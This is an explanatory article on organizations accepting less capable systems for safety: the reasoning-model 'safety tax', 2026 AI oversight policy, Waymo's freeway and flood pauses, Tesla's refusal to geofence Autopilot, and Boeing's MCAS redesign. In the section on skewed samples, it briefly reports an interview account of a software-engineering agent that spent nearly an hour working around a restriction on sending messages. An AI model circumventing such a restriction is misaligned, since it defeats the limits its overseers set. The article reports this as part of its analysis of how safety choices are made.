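# When Organizations Choose a Less Capable System Because It Is Safer

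## What counts as giving up performance for safety

A safety-performance tradeoff is a choice in which the safer option does less, costs more or arrives later than another option the organization could have used. A robotaxi company makes one when it keeps its cars off freeways they could probably handle. An aircraft manufacturer makes one when it limits how far software can move the controls against the pilot. Insulin pump makers face the same choice when they set the largest dose a pump may give on its own, and AI companies face it when they decide whether to release a finished model that might help someone break into a computer network.

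In engineering, safety does not require the absence of all risk. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts this definition with looser uses of the word in AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that safety is itself part of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe system. It therefore uses "performance" to mean whatever more specific thing trades off against safety, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability.

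### Telling a real tradeoff from an apparent one

A decision counts as giving up performance for safety only if the organization could have used a more capable option, lost something measurable by passing it over, and had safety as a main reason for doing so. Many decisions that look cautious involve no such loss.

A company that announces it is holding back a product that doesn't work yet fails on the first point. Government bans complicate this a little, because they make the banned version unavailable. In those cases, it is sensible to ask whether the organization could have used that version without the ban.

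Safety measures that don't reduce performance don't count, because the definition requires a measurable loss. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their answers and makes the models easier for people to oversee. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, seems to think all safety work is like this. "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," he told reporters at the White House in September 2026, as quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Over a long enough period he may be right, since engineers can keep improving the safe design until it catches up. *An Approach* recommends this, calling it expanding the Pareto frontier (the set of designs that no other design beats on both safety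 and performance). But an organization that has to ship a system this month can only choose among the designs it already has.

Motive is the hardest part to establish. A company may delay a product because it is short of computing power or because its lawyers are nervous, but cite safety because that sounds better in an announcement. The test requires only that safety be "a main reason" because hardly any decision would pass if it had to be the only one.

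### What the organization loses, and how freely it chose

An organization can give up performance by limiting a system to fewer places or uses, even if the system works as well as before within those limits. TTNews reported that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, suspended freeway driving in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

Lower quality is a different loss, because the system still takes on every task but performs worse. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports experiments that applied extra safety training to large reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem step by step before answering. The models became much safer, but their reasoning accuracy fell. This kind of loss is now commonly called a "safety tax." An earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues had reported that training on one of the same datasets improved reasoning on some benchmarks,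 so whether reasoning gets better or worse seems to depend on the setup. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both lost capability and the difficulty of implementing a method in that method's tax, and expects developers to favor methods that keep both low.

Giving up performance can also mean waiting longer for the better version. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and said it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Only customers without approval had to wait.

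OpenAI acted there under pressure, at the government's request, and said publicly that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Anthropic had less choice earlier the same month. Days after unveiling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it took them offline to comply with a directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Other choices are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes manufacturers recalling automated cars without prompting from the regulator, sometimes by sending out new software. Manufacturers have also issued recalls in direct response to a government investigation. In practice, voluntary and pressured choices are hard to separate, because a company that expects an order can act before it arrives and call the decision its own.

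### What one avoided harm costs

Take an invented system with two versions. Version A completes 95% of the tasks people give it and causes 2 serious harms per 10,000 tasks. Version B completes 88% and causes 0.5. Over 10,000 tasks, A completes 9,500 and B completes 8,800, so choosing B costs 700 completed tasks and avoids 1.5 harms:

(9,500 − 8,800) ÷ (2 − 0.5) = 700 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 467

B gives up about 467 completed tasks for each serious harm it avoids.

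Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the task and the harm. Almost anyone would choose B if the task is drafting a letter and the harm is a death, but A looks better if the task is getting an ambulance to the right address and the harm is a broken wrist. Most real cases fall between these, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about which system to choose. Some will care who bears the loss, since the 700 unfinished tasks belong to customers who chose the system, while the harm may fall on a bystander who didn't. There is also no settled standard for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that society has never agreed on how much risk from AI it will accept, which leaves developers free to decide.

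The 700 tasks also remain to be done. People may do them by hand, and people cause harm too. If they cause serious harm more often than about 21 times per 10,000 tasks (1.5 ÷ 700), B's advantage is gone. Much of the argument over automated driving is about this comparison with people. An estimated 39,345 people died in US traffic crashes in 2024. The Congressional Research Service describes industry groups that see automated vehicles as a way to reduce that number, and safety advocates who want more testing and stricter evaluation first. They disagree partly about how dangerous the vehicles are and partly about what to compare them with.

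It's also possible that nobody knows the true rates. If a tester runs each version on 10,000 tasks, the number of harms this rare will vary by chance. In roughly 27% of such trials, B would show at least as many harms as A, even though its true rate is a quarter of A's, so a manager who doubts that B is safer isn't necessarily being reckless.

Suppose version B is just version A with an added check that stops any task that looks dangerous. Stopping a harmless task is a false alarm, and letting a harmful one through is a miss. Nearly all of the 700 lost tasks would then be false alarms, and the remaining half a harm per 10,000 would come from misses. A stricter check would have fewer misses but more false alarms.

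*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured a trade of this kind by comparing policies for upgrading the software of embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. One policy installed every upgrade. Another checked each upgrade for compatibility first and could go back to the earlier version. After the last round, agents with unchecked upgrades succeeded at 72.9% of tasks and agents with checked upgrades at 67.4%, while checking cut the rate of unsafe activations from about 60% to zero. The evidence for the 5.5-point drop in task success is weaker than the evidence for the safety benefit. Over 15 repeated runs, the drop had a p-value of 0.094, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if there were no real difference, though the paper treats the drop as real. An unsafe activation is also not yet a harm, so these figures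 can't be used to calculate a number comparable to the 467.

### Six facts about every case

A robotaxi and an insulin pump have little in common, and comparing decisions about them requires the same information about each:

- the more capable option that existed
- what the organization lost by not using it
- who decided
- on what evidence
- under what pressure
- what happened next

Whether there was a tradeoff depends on what more capable option the organization had and what performance it lost by rejecting it. Who made the decision, and under what pressure, shows whether the choice was voluntary or forced. The evidence shows whether anyone had measured the danger or only suspected it. The outcome is less informative than it looks, because usually no harm follows a successful safe choice, and the same would be true if the danger had never been real.

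### Who approves what

Who decides depends heavily on the industry. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the product before anyone uses it. The agency first issues a type certificate, which approves the design after ground and flight tests, and then a production certificate, which authorizes mass production, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Each aircraft also needs its own certificate under federal law, as reproduced by OpenJurist. To get one, it must match the approved design and be in condition for safe operation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before sale, and generally exempts the lowest-risk ones. Manufacturers must demonstrate that the riskiest devices are safe and effective, while for many others they need only show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. The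 FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* warns that more oversight than a device needs can delay patients' access to it.

Makers of road vehicles, by contrast, need permission in advance mainly when they want an exemption from safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates and can require recalls afterwards. In 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, a car without traditional human controls, after Tesla had already put driverless Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The agency is now rewriting standards that assumed a human driver. When it updated its braking rules, it said it was also developing performance requirements for automated vehicles in real-world driving and would keep using its powers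 over defects in the meantime.

AI companies still largely decide for themselves which capabilities require which safeguards, in written policies they call safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that California's law sets no minimum for what a company must promise, and that a company can drop a promise by publishing a new policy.

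The federal position shifted considerably during 2026, and observers disagree about where it now stands. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that nothing in the section creating this arrangement authorizes mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,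 also describes it as de facto licensing. The June directive against Anthropic's models lends some support to this criticism.

In September, six large AI developers and chipmakers signed safety commitments with no enforcement mechanism. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, see as formalizing what the administration already does.

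### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

When an organization keeps the more capable version of a system despite a known danger, outsiders mostly learn of it because something went wrong. OpenAI employees raised concerns about the security of its models months before a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball recounts that the New York Times, drawing on company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored these concerns, but only after the breach. The Times probably would not have published the story otherwise.

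Suppose 100 companies choose version A of the invented system and each runs 1,000 tasks. About 18 of them will see a serious harm. Anyone who studies accidents will see only those 18, not the other 82 or so that made the same choice, and may conclude that choosing A usually ends badly.

Interviews reveal some hidden cases. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that some teams building AI agents for software engineering were reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance, even when they recognized the risk. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one participant said. Another described an agent that worked for nearly an hour to get around a restriction on sending messages. People will say such things anonymously, but interviews can't show how common this reluctance is, because the people who agree to talk are not a random sample.

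Safe choices are even harder to find. When an engineer rejects a risky design at an early meeting, there is no accident or recall to report, and often no document that outsiders will read. The official record of automated driving has the same gap. Manufacturers must report a crash to NHTSA if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of it, but they can choose whether to provide an account of their own precautions. The Congressional Research Service counts 33 companies that have done so since 2017, and 24 of those accounts were public in March 2026. Companies have little reason to mention in these accounts the safer designs they turned down.

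## Limiting where and when a vehicle may drive itself

A company can often restrict its vehicles to certain roads or weather within a day, while repairing the software takes weeks, so it tends to impose these limits first when something goes wrong. Waymo did this in spring 2026, after its cars drove into freeway construction zones and onto flooded roads. Tesla, by contrast, did not confine its driver assistance to suitable roads when US crash investigators asked it to in 2017.

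### From an incident to a limit

Waymo sets the first limits before new software reaches the public. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the company approves a release. Managers decide which roads and weather to include (denser fog, for example), cap the miles the fleet may drive, divide those miles among cities and plan a gradual rollout. Specialists report on twelve safety criteria, a steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision.

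Limits can tighten once the software is on the road. In Waymo's 2026 cases the process ran roughly like this:

1. Someone reports an event. Waymo (2020) named its employees, its riders and the public among its sources.
2. The Field Safety Committee, which deals with problems in live service, reviews the event and narrows the permitted roads or weather. It can also suspend service altogether.
3. Staff change the maps so that cars no longer use the excluded roads, and hold cars back when the weather is too risky.
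4. Engineers look for the cause, then write and test a fix.
5. The Safety Board reviews the evidence and decides whether to recall the vehicles.
6. Waymo installs the fix and lifts the limit, sometimes in one city before another.

The main advantage of having both a committee and a board is speed. The committee can act before anyone knows what caused a problem, because it only needs enough evidence to justify a temporary loss of service. According to Favarò and colleagues, a single event can block a whole release or restrict cars already in service, and both have happened.

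### Freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025. It had already run them for employees and their guests for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. No other US company was selling driverless rides on highways.

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone, and five similar events followed on April 19, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to help its cars detect closures and respond to them better.

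Despite those measures, on May 18 seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it. Better information about planned closures seems to have been a large part of the April response, but it can't correct software that ranks hazards in the wrong order. The committee met on May 19 and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Two days later Waymo announced that it had paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

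The Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1 and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. On June 8 it decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The committee's second restriction had already been in place for almost three weeks, so the recall added little immediate protection, but it put the defect on the public record and committed Waymo to a remedy.

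Waymo's June 17 recall filing described the remedy in about a sentence in NHTSA's records, but the July 2 update gives more detail. The new software is better at recognizing freeway construction zones, gives them priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone. It began installing the software on June 16 and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29.

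Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but paying passengers seem to have waited longer. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported on July 29 that freeway rides had returned in Phoenix, about ten weeks after the pause. Gizmodo reported that San Francisco and Los Angeles were due to follow within days, and quoted a Waymo statement that freeway driving would resume across the company's "entire service area", which would include Miami.

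Waymo based the pause on 13 events from April 11 through May 18. The company told Fox Business, for *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, there would be about one event for every 29,000 times a car went through a construction zone. The rate on freeways was probably much higher, because the 10,000 apparently includes construction on ordinary streets. Seven cars also made the same mistake in one region on one day, which looks like the result of a flaw in their shared software.

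No regulator is known to have ordered the pause, but Waymo was under pressure. On May 19 a passenger posted online that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). NHTSA already had two investigations of the company open, one about school buses and one about a robotaxi that had struck a child near a school.

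### Floods

On April 20, the day the committee first met about the Phoenix freeways, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek.

Waymo imposed new limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, as it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Safety Board decided on April 24 to recall 3,791 vehicles. The new limits served as the interim remedy while Waymo worked on a final one.

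A month after the San Antonio incident, the limits failed to keep an empty Waymo off a flooded street in Atlanta. The car drove in during a storm on May 20 and sat there for about an hour, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. Waymo said the street flooding began before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood alert, one of the signals the company used to prepare its fleet. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* describes this as the failure of a software patch. The patch was an operating limit designed to keep cars away from floods Waymo could anticipate, so it was little help when a car met one that nobody had forecast.

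Waymo then set a much broader limit by stopping all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been closed since late April, so five of the company's 11 cities now had no robotaxi service. Closing a whole city means Waymo doesn't have to predict which streets will flood, but it also ends trips on dry streets. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the pause the right short-term response. In the long term, he said, a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

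Smith also pointed out that Waymo needs data on these situations, and a car that stays in the depot whenever it rains hard collects none. He suggested that Waymo would probably have to send cars out with human drivers or supervisors to collect it. Unless the company runs such tests, a limit that lasts too long can delay the fix that would allow the company to lift it.

### What the pauses cost

Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week when it announced the pauses, and was aiming for a million by the end of the year. It didn't say how many rides it lost. The freeway restriction made trips slower for many passengers because cars took surface streets instead (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Over the following holiday weekend, riders couldn't take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway (SFist, 2026).

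The flood closures stopped service completely, but in smaller markets. Waymo's published running totals of driverless miles for five areas rose by about 50.7 million between March and June. Austin and Atlanta accounted for 8.5 million of those miles, about a sixth, though their share would have been somewhat larger without the pauses. The fleet averaged 3.9 million miles a week, close to the 4 million Waymo had cited earlier in the year. The pauses may have reduced driving by more than this suggests, because Waymo was trying to double its rides and would have expected its mileage to grow.

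It is less clear when service resumed in the flooded cities. Electrek (2026) expected San Antonio to reopen in May, but it was still closed on May 21, and Waymo gave no reopening dates for the other four cities. The mileage totals don't show this either, because they include seven weeks of driving before the Atlanta incident.

### The highway product Google abandoned

Years earlier, Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, gave up a different highway product. By 2012 its software could drive on freeways while a person supervised, and the project lent cars to Google employees to try. The employees promised to watch the road the whole time, but video from inside the cars showed that some didn't. One searched the back seat for a laptop while traveling at 65 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that test users had also napped and put on makeup.

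Google dropped the product and decided to build cars that needed no human driver. It based the decision on recordings of a few people's behavior, without a crash or an order from a regulator. This meant giving up sales it might have made within a few years, and the public didn't get freeway rides from Waymo until 2025.

Limiting the system to certain roads wouldn't have helped, since the employees were already on the freeways it was built for. They stopped paying attention because the software drove well enough that watching it seemed unnecessary, and improving it would probably have made them even less attentive.

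### Tesla's refusal

Tesla sold a supervised system called Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. In 2016 a Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a truck near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and examined, among other issues, where such systems should operate.

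In September 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to get better at detecting when a driver had stopped paying attention. According to IndustryWeek, the other five replied and described what they were doing. Tesla never formally answered. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to Tesla about the silence in October 2021, but as PBS explained at the time, the NTSB can only make recommendations, so it could not compel the company.

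Tesla argued that a Level 2 system needs no such restriction because the driver has to pay attention anyway. On this view, drivers decide when the system is appropriate, as they do with ordinary cruise control. Homendy criticized this position in her letter, as described in Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*. The argument's weakness is that it relies on drivers paying attention, which Google's employees had stopped doing. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether using Autopilot outside its intended conditions was an unreasonable risk, and NHTSA (2020) addressed this request in its reply to the board. Tesla later contended in court that NHTSA had rejected the 2017 recommendations.

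On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. The owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him turn it on there (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025). The car limited Autopilot to 45 mph off the highway, so it could evidently distinguish one type of road from another, and Tesla could have used the same information to block Autosteer there.

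McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding the speed limit, and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a high degree of control over the car. Tesla responded with a voluntary recall in 2023 but still didn't restrict Autopilot by type of road. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since then.

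The victims' side sued Tesla, and the case reached a jury in July 2025. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser who testified for the plaintiffs, said other manufacturers were already using geofencing, which blocks a system outside approved areas. Asked why Tesla wasn't, she said she believed it was "a way to sell more cars", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had previously called her biased against the company.

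In August the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) lists two main design defects that the plaintiffs alleged, the failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and poor monitoring of the driver. Because they alleged both, it's hard to say how much the missing road limit contributed to the verdict.

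It is also uncertain whether geofencing would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that it wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been looking for his phone even without Autopilot. But he had a record of relying on the system too much. He had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car, and he often got Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.

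In February 2026, a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

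### Can a limit cost lives?

When Waymo stops service in a city, many of its passengers travel with a human driver instead, and the company's crash data suggest that this raises their risk of a serious crash. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a 95% reduction, or about 55 fewer crashes. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction was 82%.

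Waymo calculated these figures itself, and *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison with human drivers exists, but it uses public crash reports, so other researchers can check the results. It doesn't correct for serious crashes that human drivers never report, which if anything makes people look safer than they are. The gap is wide enough that it would probably remain even if the data contained a fair amount of error. Deaths are so rare, though, that even 271 million miles of driving is too little to establish much about them.

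The figures can be used to estimate what a closure costs. Atlanta's fleet drove about 3.2 million miles from April through June, or roughly 250,000 a week. Suppose Waymo closes the city for a week and average human drivers cover all those miles:

250,000 × (0.21 − 0.01) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.05

The closure would lead to about 0.05 extra serious crashes, or one for every 20 weeks of closure. It would still be worthwhile if it kept one car out of a flood that had more than a 1 in 20 chance of seriously hurting someone. Both cars that made the news were empty, but one ended up in a creek, so those odds seem plausible for a car with passengers. A six-hour closure while the storm passed would lead to only about 0.002 extra serious crashes. It therefore matters how precisely a company can set its limits, and a forecast that lets it close for just an afternoon could be very valuable.

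This estimate uses the average for all five areas because Atlanta's record is too short. Waymo had no serious crashes there in 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time.

A bigger problem with applying the averages to the decisions Waymo faced is that Waymo earned its record while operating limits kept it out of many of the conditions it handled badly. A low crash rate on ordinary days reveals little about how a car would do on a flooded road, which is what matters when a storm is coming. The data are even less useful for freeways, because the human benchmark excludes them. Freeways also tend to have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a passenger who switched to a human driver for a freeway trip probably took on less extra risk than the 95% figure suggests.

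Tesla's supporters make a related argument about liability. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the business group and its allies warn that verdicts like the one in Florida will push carmakers to abandon driver assistance, and that people will die as a result. They add that geofencing wasn't standard in 2019 and that extra safeguards can create new dangers. For example, automatic braking might stop a car for a phantom hazard and cause a rear-end collision. The same worry influenced Uber's braking design. They give no comparable example for geofencing. Removing Autopilot altogether might well lead to more deaths, if the system prevents more crashes than it causes, but geofencing would have left it available on the highways it was designed for.

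## Giving automatic controls less authority in aircraft and insulin pumps

Besides restricting where a system may run, engineers can limit its authority, meaning how much it can do before a person must act or can overrule it. They choose which sensors can trigger an action, how large the action may be, how often it may repeat, and when control returns to a person. Reducing a system's authority limits the damage it can do when sensor readings are wrong, but also makes it less helpful when they are correct.

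Boeing gave flight-control software on its 737 MAX airliner a lot of authority, then reduced that authority after two crashes killed 346 people. The medical device maker Medtronic put tight limits on its first automated insulin pump and loosened them in a later model.

### How the original MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, as in a tight turn or close to a stall, the new engines made the control column lighter to pull than regulations allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct this. It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and airliners rarely meet the conditions it was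 designed for.

Boeing could change how much MCAS was able to do, but it couldn't remove the system. According to the FAA (2020), the aircraft would break the handling rules without MCAS, and Boeing had not proposed a comparable replacement.

The original version of MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. The pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which also moves the stabilizer. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer from its current position, and after several commands, pulling back on the column could no longer hold the nose up.

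Pilots could formally overrule MCAS at any time, because two cutout switches removed electrical power from the stabilizer. A Lion Air crew used them on October 28, 2018, after a newly installed sensor gave false readings, and landed safely in Jakarta. The next day, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, after a faulty sensor had set off MCAS four times.

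Between the two crashes, the FAA relied on pilots to make up for the software's flaws. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive requiring crews to follow a revised procedure while Boeing began work on a permanent fix. The FAA had concluded from the safe Lion Air flight that an average crew with no prior warning could handle the failure. The flight was weak evidence for this, because the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, had recognized the problem and told the other two what to do. The directive was in force when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and the committee says the pilots on that flight had correctly diagnosed the sensor failure.

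In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The MCAS version that Boeing later sold moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the unwanted movement would have been about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and could have reached the full 2.5 degrees after 10. Boeing didn't give the test result to the FAA, and the committee acknowledges that no rule required it to.

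### What the redesign changed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the European Union and others had already done so. Boeing first proposed changing when MCAS switched on and how it reset. The FAA then widened its review to the rest of the system that moves the stabilizer, and adopted the stricter principle that safe flight after any foreseeable failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

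| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two, compared with each other |
| Largest single command | 2.5 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | Once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Limit on total movement | None that preserved control with the column | Switches off while the column alone can still control the aircraft |
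| If the sensors disagree | Could keep acting on the faulty one | Switches off for the rest of the flight |

Boeing did not change the largest single command MCAS can give. It made the system safer by making false activations less likely and preventing activations from adding up. MCAS now pauses if the pilot trims against it, and afterwards it can use only what remains of the original command. It can't activate again until the angle of attack falls well below the level that triggered it.

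The new check switches MCAS off when the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The faulty Lion Air sensor was off by 21 degrees, so the check would almost certainly have switched MCAS off before it did any harm. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for ordinary differences between sensors on opposite sides of the aircraft. A lower threshold would more often switch MCAS off when both sensors were working properly.

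MCAS can still run on one sensor, but only when the aircraft has detected an electrical fault in the other and is ignoring that sensor. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and if one did occur, MCAS could still give only one command.

Boeing mainly gave up availability. When the sensors disagree, the crew loses both MCAS and Speed Trim, an older function that adjusts the stabilizer as the aircraft's speed changes. The crew must then fly with a lighter control column near a stall, possibly while other instruments are also giving false readings. This loss seems small, since the FAA and Boeing tested stalls with both functions on and off and found the aircraft's basic behavior acceptable either way.

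The safeguard also added little hardware cost, because the second sensor was already on the aircraft. Making the change late cost Boeing far more. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and spent more than 60,000 hours on its review. By January 2020 Boeing had put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, according to a Guardian report that the House committee cites.

### The safer options Boeing had turned down

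Boeing had earlier chances to design the aircraft more cautiously. In 2015 an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing went ahead with the single-sensor design. The committee documents other refusals in more detail, and most of them stemmed from Boeing's commercial goal of letting 737 NG pilots move to the MAX without simulator training.

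One was synthetic airspeed, a backup estimate of how fast the aircraft is moving through the air. Aircraft normally measure this with tubes that sense air pressure, and a blocked or damaged tube can give a false speed. A synthetic system calculates the speed independently from satellite positioning, the last known wind, the angle of attack and the direction the aircraft is pointing. Because the calculation uses the angle of attack, it can also help reveal a bad sensor. Boeing already had this kind of system on its larger 787.

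In February 2013 an employee warned in an internal Boeing email that making synthetic airspeed standard on the MAX "would likely jeopardize" the plan to keep training at Level B, which excludes simulators. A year later, an internal document recommended synthetic airspeed for both the 737 NG and the MAX, as one of eight changes meant to reduce accidents in which pilots lose control. Such accidents and events killed 1,493 people on board Boeing aircraft between 2002 and 2011. According to the document, the 737 was the only Boeing model with no way to replace false air data on a display with correct data.

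Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal complaint after the second crash. According to The Daily Herald, he wrote that managers had twice rejected synthetic airspeed because of its cost and possible effect on training, and that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had rejected it for the same reasons when someone raised it a third time. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told the committee he hadn't known of any effort to install it until he saw press reports.

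It is much less clear that synthetic airspeed would have saved anyone. Ewbank himself wasn't sure it would have prevented the crashes, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*. A former senior Boeing employee confirmed that executives had discussed the system, but doubted that the MAX could calculate synthetic airspeed at all, since it has fewer sensors than the 787 (TravelPulse's *Engineer Claims Boeing Prioritized Cost Over Safety During 737 MAX Development*). The committee claims only that the system might have given the Lion Air crew another clue; the Ethiopian crew already knew which instrument had failed.

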